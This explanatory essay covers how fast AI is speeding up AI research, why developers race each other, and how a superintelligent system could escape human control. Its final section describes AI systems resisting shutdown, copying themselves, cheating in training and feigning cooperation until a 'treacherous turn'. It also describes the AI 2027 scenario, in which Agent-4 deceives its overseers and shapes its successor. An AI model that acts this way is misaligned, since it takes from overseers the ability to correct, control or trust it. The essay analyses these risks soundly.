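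Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based extrapolations with OpenAI and Google data on tasks that their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This growth matters more than the gap's current size, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, a constant factor of 33 would amount to only a year and a half of progress. If the gap keeps growing, the doubling time on benchmarks is a poor guide to the pace of actual research.

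### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the study for eleven weeks, from August to October. They examined Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

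The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered METR's figure to 1.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits the same points with growth at 1.63 times the old rate after a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, which matters for forecasting because such a jump might not happen again.

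Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI attributes an earlier acceleration to a change of method, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the new acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, but says other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Readers cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic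 during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it does accept free use of their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly, writing in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). That record makes the overall verdict more credible, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

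Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report called it plausible that the overall figure did exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at two, provided that AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic later told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

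Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in research labour. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, hardware adds about 0.57 orders of magnitude to effective compute each year and algorithms add about 0.48, for a total of 1.05. If the total doubles to 2.10 while hardware's contribution stays the same, algorithms must supply 1.53, about 3.2 times as much as before. Cotra, with slightly different assumptions, gets 2.5 to 3 times and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

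Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which fits. But METR (2026) warns that programmers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. In its trial with experienced open-source programmers, AI tools from early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer. A later round suggested that AI had begun to save time. Returning participants took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, but the tasks and programmers likely to benefit most were often missing from the experiment.

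Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) used a standard economic model to calculate that, if the new code were as good as the old, an engineer who used to spend half the day coding would do 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. That is far below Cotra's 10, though it leaves out any help with other work and describes a period several months earlier. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had guessed only 1.55. These estimates differ too much to support a precise figure for how much faster the researchers now work.

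Anthropic has begun publishing a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an extrapolation of the data by the commentator Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. For now, METR finds that AI cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The explosion model assumes full automation, and METR measured an earlier stage at Anthropic, so we cannot infer r from the speed-up so far.

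### The sceptics' case

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI would keep accelerating for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Very few processes grow like that for long, so he puts the burden of proof on those who predict it, and finds that the best-known arguments, by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, do not meet it. He also gives reasons to doubt the claim. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and physical limits constrain chips and energy. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

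Diminishing returns don't settle whether there would be an intelligence explosion, because ideas can get much harder to find while r in the explosion model stays well above 1. Thorstad cites the finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But over those four decades the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5. The r for software may well be different.

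The argument from linear gains depends on the units. A chess rating is a logarithmic scale of winning odds, so a steady rise in the rating means an exponential rise in the odds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit that represents the same amount of improvement at every point on the scale. This weakens Thorstad's argument and, equally, any claim that AI ability is growing "exponentially", including claims based on time horizons.

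Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Eth and Davidson consider two. Training a new system takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a great deal of computing power. They think workarounds could still permit a runaway loop. For instance, a developer could use each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of building a larger model. How much such workarounds help depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If progress rises with the square root of labour, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research ten times faster. But if a third of every project is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, no amount of labour can make research more than three times faster. A speed-up of two or three times is possible in both cases, so observing one would not show whether research could become much faster or was already near its limit.

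*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the second case, but this is one of the places where Anthropic redacted the analysis.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires organisations, laws and habits to change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks measure what is easy to score, and that much knowledge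 comes only from trying things in the world, where costs and safety rules limit the pace. On this view, AI's power over the world would not jump suddenly even if AI research did.

Evidence from 2026 bears on some of these claims. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which should not have happened if diminishing returns already cancelled the benefit of automating research. The speed-up also surprised some people who expected automation to matter. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence gives more support to Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about benchmarks. Models did much worse on METR's judgement tasks than on coding, which Kapoor told MIT Technology Review did not surprise him, and Naam's comparison suggests a similar gap in everyday research.

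Thorstad's main claim is about acceleration sustained over many doublings, so one fast year at one company cannot test it. It is also too early to judge a forecast about decades of adoption. But that forecast may apply least to AI research, because a frontier developer can use a new model to work on the next one without waiting for a regulator, a buyer or a redesigned factory.

### Time to correct mistakes

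Speed matters for safety because it determines how long people have to notice and correct an error before a more capable system arrives. Some checks take a fixed amount of time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and its study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If AI progress became twice as fast, those eleven weeks would bring as much progress as 22 weeks did before. If it became ten times as fast, they would bring more than two years' worth, and the company might replace a model several times before investigators finished their report on it. AI could speed up the checks too, but people would then be relying on AI systems to judge other AI systems.

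If r is above 1, the time available to study each generation of systems also shrinks with every doubling, while the systems become more capable and their mistakes more harmful. If r is below 1, that time grows with each generation.

Even at the present pace, outside reviewers struggle to keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

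## Why do developers race to build something they call dangerous?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with him. Yet none of their companies has left the race. The usual explanation is that a company or country that slows down alone only lets a rival build superintelligence first. Whether that is true depends on what the competitors know about each other, how they expect each other to behave and what the winner would gain.

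### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the explanation into mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ (mu). A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
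- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- n is the number of teams.
- e is the enmity between them. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

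Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. The stronger team would like to be completely safe, but that would lower its score to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The weaker team would then set its own safety just below 0.7 and win, because a 70% chance of success is better than none. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety until the weaker team would gain nothing by overtaking it. This level of safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, or 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3. The stronger team still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

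If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The weaker team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because it values a rival's success half as much as its own. A 60% chance of the rival's success is worth as much to it as a 30% chance of its own.

In both examples, neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues derived general formulas for the chance of disaster in equilibrium. The table uses these formulas with µ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

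| | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

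Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is always safest when teams can't tell whether they are ahead or behind, because they then have less reason to take risks. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Benchmarks and frequent public releases have since given frontier developers a fairly good idea of where they all stand. Outside inspection could help rivals trust each other, but it might also show them how close the race is. Secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, makes agreements harder to reach.

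The model leaves out a good deal, including negotiation between teams and the possibility of more than one prize. At the model's highest level of enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster that might kill its own members. Few real people have those preferences, and without them, an agreement to slow down may be much easier to reach.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who settle for hares if they don't trust each other.

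In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is therefore better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

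But they chose those numbers to illustrate the idea, and the result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, a state needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. If it is 12, racing is always better and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments may also be in different games, because one that thinks it could easily control a superintelligence may value racing alone at 12 while the other values it at 2.

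Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when each situation would arise. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and put no upper limit on how bad a catastrophe could be. If it is bad enough compared with the prize, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it is mild enough, both race, and they are most likely to do so when they are nearly level. In between, there can be a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause look limited at present but are improving, because governments and the public are taking the danger more seriously.

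### Money, staff and status

Companies also compete for the revenue and investment they need to pay for the next round of training, and a developer with a weaker model has a harder time getting either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse.

Leaders can also lose their jobs if their company falls behind. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, connects the shake-up with the laboratory's slow progress. Many employees also have a stake in the race because they hold shares that are worth more if their company does well.

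Prestige is harder to measure, but the dispute over who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that being first matters to these companies even when the prize money is trivial to them. Some developers may simply want to see superintelligence exist. Jordan Schneider, editor of the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that science fiction about a utopia after AGI has deeply shaped the people building AI in the West, though he calls this "sort of a hot take". If he is right, these people would want to build superintelligence even if they had no rivals.

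Rivalry with China gives American developers an argument that politicians find persuasive. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain from looser regulation. It also questions whether the US government has consistently acted as though it were in such a race. The government now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would make little sense if the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world.

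### What insiders say

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he thought the companies were more focused on beating each other. He also wrote that executives who choose their words carefully in public express fear in private.

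Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it is hard to believe that his warning was marketing. People often dismiss such warnings that way because a product that could end the world sounds impressive. Giving up the equity shows that he means what he says, but not that he is right about the danger or his colleagues' motives. Hubinger's estimate is not unusual. Smith cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5–10%, depending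 on the wording, and the average was 15–20%. Geoffrey Hinton left Google over similar fears in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024.

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several frontier developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 soon afterwards (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", citing intense competition as one reason.

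Only a small minority of staff signed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a rough count from the first evening, with employee numbers taken from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though the share was much higher among well-known researchers. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. Still, the letter is what one would expect from people who think they are in a stag hunt. They would consider going slower if everyone did, and want a government to make that possible.

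### The "race to the top"

Amodei defends taking part by arguing that AI's risks depend on how people build it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes responsible behaviour something its rivals have to copy. The company publishes its safety methods so that others can use them, and attracts staff and customers who care about safety. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

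He also argues that stopping would be a mistake because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could give up part of it to work on safety when AI development became most dangerous.

One objection is that a strong competitor makes everyone else go faster, whatever its intentions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if a newcomer with a capability of 0.8 joins the two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity of 1, the leader's margin shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. Its safety level therefore falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. A newcomer with a capability of 1.5 would instead win by a margin of 0.6 and cut the chance of disaster to 40%. On these assumptions, a careful company reduces the risk if it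 gets far ahead but increases it if it only makes the race closer.

Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He disputes the assumption that safety always slows a company down. If a reputation for safety brings in better researchers, or if published methods make precautions cheaper for everyone, a careful company could make the whole industry safer without a huge lead.

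There is some evidence on each side. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month, Anthropic and five of its competitors and suppliers signed the White House accord, which advocated similar steps. The practice seems to be spreading, though signing a voluntary accord is much easier than giving evaluators that access. But the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic means that a company founded to make AI safer is helping to set a pace that its own chief executive considers too fast.

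Amodei says Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. The case for building up a lead also depends on someone being willing to use it to slow down. OpenAI has briefly paused some of its training, but a week or two is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain for alignment research. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, so an American lead might not improve safety much.

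### What would the winner gain?

The argument for racing is strongest if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that for this to happen, the system would have to improve the country's military power too quickly for rivals to catch up, and it would also have to defeat those rivals' nuclear deterrents.

They then accept this premise for the sake of argument and show that it also makes the race much more dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. Very rapid progress would leave little time to work out how to control the system. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so winning the race would be a poor way to protect democracy. A country would have to survive all three dangers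 to benefit from winning. If superintelligence brought no decisive advantage, coming second would be much less frightening.

Many experts doubt the premise. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that superintelligence would make a rival's deterrent useless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this, according to Rendall and colleagues. Spies might also steal the technology before its owner could benefit much from it.

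It is harder to reject the more modest premise that better AI could gradually make a country richer and its armed forces more effective, as electricity did. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States may want to keep a general technological lead, but argue that it can do so without racing to superintelligence. They are addressing governments, though, and their argument applies less to companies, because a developer with the best model can make a lot of money from it whether or not it would defeat anyone's nuclear deterrent.

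The physicist Anthony Aguirre questions whether the winner of the race would gain any power. He works with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls AGI "power-absorbing rather than power-granting". According to the newsletter Import AI, his later paper *Control Inversion* warns that increasingly capable AI systems will take power from people instead of giving it to them.

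This could happen because of speed alone. Suppose a system thinks a thousand times as fast as the people in charge of it. While they met for an hour to decide what it should do next, it could do about six weeks of thinking. They could make it wait for their approval and lose most of the advantage they had raced for, or they could let it decide for itself. A perfectly aligned system might still do what they wanted. Aguirre's claim is therefore most convincing if alignment remains unsolved, and racing makes that more likely because it leaves less time to solve it.

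### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Thompson says he often hears people in the AI industry argue that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Most of the evidence suggests that China's government has not made superintelligence a national goal. Its main AI policy in recent years, "AI+", promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, science and other fields. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, finds that Beijing prefers cheap, open-weight systems that it can export, because it thinks the country with the most powerful model may not end up dominant.

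Chinese leaders also talk about safety. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo (Xinhua, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步*, 2026). In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). A later *Qiushi* commentary, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), says that AI must always remain under human control but also calls for room for industry to experiment.

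Official statements like these are easy to make. The open-weight models are better evidence, because a government that expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world would probably not let its best companies give their work away. But publishing models is also a sensible strategy for companies that are behind and want customers, so we can't infer from it what Beijing would do if China took the lead.

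China's AI companies are more ambitious than its government. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say they are aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the goal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", though his impression is that Chinese developers take AGI seriously and superintelligence much less so. They have far less computing power than their American rivals. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and other contact with the physical world, rather than through a sudden software explosion.

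Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks that most people underestimate these companies' interest in AGI. He told Thompson that the companies see themselves as fast followers. They expect to use what American companies learn about alignment and security. If American frontier development slowed, they would probably slow down too at first, not least because they would have weaker models to distil. But it would also help them catch up, and Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that two states are most likely to race when they are almost level.

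## How could a superintelligent system escape human control?

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The standard argument that superintelligence could bring it about has four premises:

1. Training does not reliably produce the aims that developers intend.
2. Most aims make resources and continued operation useful.
3. A system far more capable than people could defeat their attempts to correct it.
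4. A single failure that nobody detects in time could therefore be permanent.

None of this requires a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Bostrom set out most of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the bleakest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

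### Does training produce the intended aims?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because nobody writes a system's aims into it. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims could produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. It left people with a taste for sugar and sex, which helped them do so until they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligence could change its surroundings far more than people can, so its learned aims could diverge further from the intended ones.

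Greater intelligence would not by itself correct a misaligned goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A misaligned superintelligence might understand perfectly what its developers wanted and still pursue something else.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute this premise in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They argue that if the number of possible aims determined which ones a system was likely to learn, neural networks would hardly ever work on new data, because far more settings of the weights fit only the training examples than fit new ones too. In practice networks generalise well, so training must strongly favour some solutions over others. Developers can also choose the examples, inspect the results and train again, none of which was possible in evolution.

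This is a good objection to the counting, but it doesn't settle which aims training favours. "Do what scores well" also generalises smoothly, and it scores higher than "do what the developer intended" wherever the scoring contains a mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents cheated in increasingly complex ways and the training then reinforced the cheating. That supports the claim that training is unreliable, but not the much stronger claim that it nearly always produces aims fatal to people.

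Finding such errors takes time. A developer in a hurry tests fewer situations and may simply train away any bad behaviour the tests expose, which can stop the behaviour without changing the aim behind it.

### Why would it seek power?

Bostrom called the second premise "instrumental convergence". Intermediate goals such as staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources help with a very wide range of final goals. For example, a system that aims to prove a theorem can do more with extra computers. It can't finish the proof if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death.

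The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined agents with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices they would tend to favour. He found that they would tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but he found no bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list. He concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. Many aims are also limited. A system that only has to book a flight by five o'clock gains little from taking over a data centre, and might fail if someone caught it trying.

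However, money and computing power are among the most common ways to keep choices open, so Gallow's biases may lead to much the same behaviour in practice. Developers also train agents to persist at long, difficult tasks, where extra resources help most, rather than choosing their aims at random. Sienicki and Sienicki state a version of the premise that survives the objection. They say that access and continued operation can become useful for achieving other goals, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

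### Could people still correct it?

A developer can stop a model today by ending the program that runs it. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence whose aims conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to prevent this, and might do so by persuading its overseers or by copying itself elsewhere.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, objects that intelligence alone gives a system neither knowledge nor control. Archimedes could not have worked out relativity, however clever he was, because nobody had yet made the necessary observations. A superintelligence that needed new technology to overpower people would have to run experiments, which take time.

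Luuk models this as a search through a list of ideas. An agent goes straight to the best idea with probability β (beta), which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. If r is the share of ideas that work, a more intelligent agent (β₁) finds the next working idea faster than a less intelligent one (β₂) by a factor of

M = (β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) ÷ (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r)

Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent. If half the ideas work, the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred works, it is 8.3 times as fast, and at these values of β it can never be more than 9 times as fast. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best available idea took about 95 times as long in a setting with slow physical tests as in a digital one. Requiring the agent to wait for authorisation at some points cut the superintelligence's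 advantage in the digital setting from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

The ceiling of 9 follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. The agents can only choose from an existing list, so a cleverer agent can't invent a quicker test. The ceiling also depends on how good people are assumed to be, and would be 100 if β for people were 0.009.

Luuk accepts that the argument is weakest for purely digital attacks, where tests take seconds. Breaking into computers, earning money and persuading people require no new physics. Luuk also concedes that if every complex system had a flaw that gave access to something critical, and a superintelligence could always find it, controls would be futile and only alignment would help. But whether a power station or laboratory has such a flaw depends on how people designed it. For example, a rule that two people must turn physical keys is hard to defeat from inside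 a computer.

Even without an attack, a developer in a hurry can weaken this defence. The fastest way to do AI research may be to let AI systems design, train and test their successors with little supervision. If nobody has verified those systems, the developer has given them control that they would otherwise have had to take.

### Would one failure be permanent?

A misaligned system might behave well while it was too weak to take control. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Suppose such a system would gain 100 from taking control, 20 from continuing to cooperate and nothing from a failed attempt. Trying to take control would be its better option only if its chance of success were above 20%. In every test where its chance was lower, it would behave like an aligned system.

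Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes alignment unlike most engineering. Developers can practise on systems that could not take over, but their methods then have to work the first time on one that could. They compare it to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it has left.

Critics reply that capability may grow steadily rather than in a single leap. Each system would then be only somewhat stronger than the last, and the weaker ones would fail in ways that people can survive and learn from. Several companies will probably have systems of similar strength, so one that misbehaved might face others that didn't. This argument is reasonable if progress is slow enough to study each generation, but the speed of takeoff is disputed. It also assumes that developers will act on warnings, when a company under pressure from a rival has a strong incentive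 to dismiss ambiguous ones.

A claim of permanence also needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster need not kill everyone. An argument for extinction has to show why survival and recovery would both fail. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain influence over their future, requires less than extinction and might happen gradually.

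### *AI 2027* and its two endings

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that involves all four premises. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its research. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models and stays close behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so each does almost a year's work in a week.

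In the scenario, Agent-4 has learned to put success at its tasks ahead of honesty, and it starts working against its overseers. Safety staff find signs of deception, but no proof. A Chinese rival is only about two months behind, and the scenario branches on whether a committee of company leaders and government officials decides to keep using Agent-4.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
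| The warning signs | OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until they disappear | OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, investigates and shuts it down |
| The next system | Agent-4 designs it, and it serves Agent-4's aims | People build it, starting from older and weaker models |
| The system's reasoning | People can't follow it | The system has to reason in English |
| The outcome | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | People survive, with a small group in charge of superintelligence |

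Agent-4 is the same system in both endings, which differ because of how the committee responds to an ambiguous warning about it. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. In the other, it investigates the warning and refuses to let Agent-4 build its successor.

Racing gives a developer more to lose by choosing the safer option. If OpenBrain spent a month investigating, it would lose half its lead and more than four years of work from each copy of Agent-4. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind, so the same investigation would use up the whole lead.

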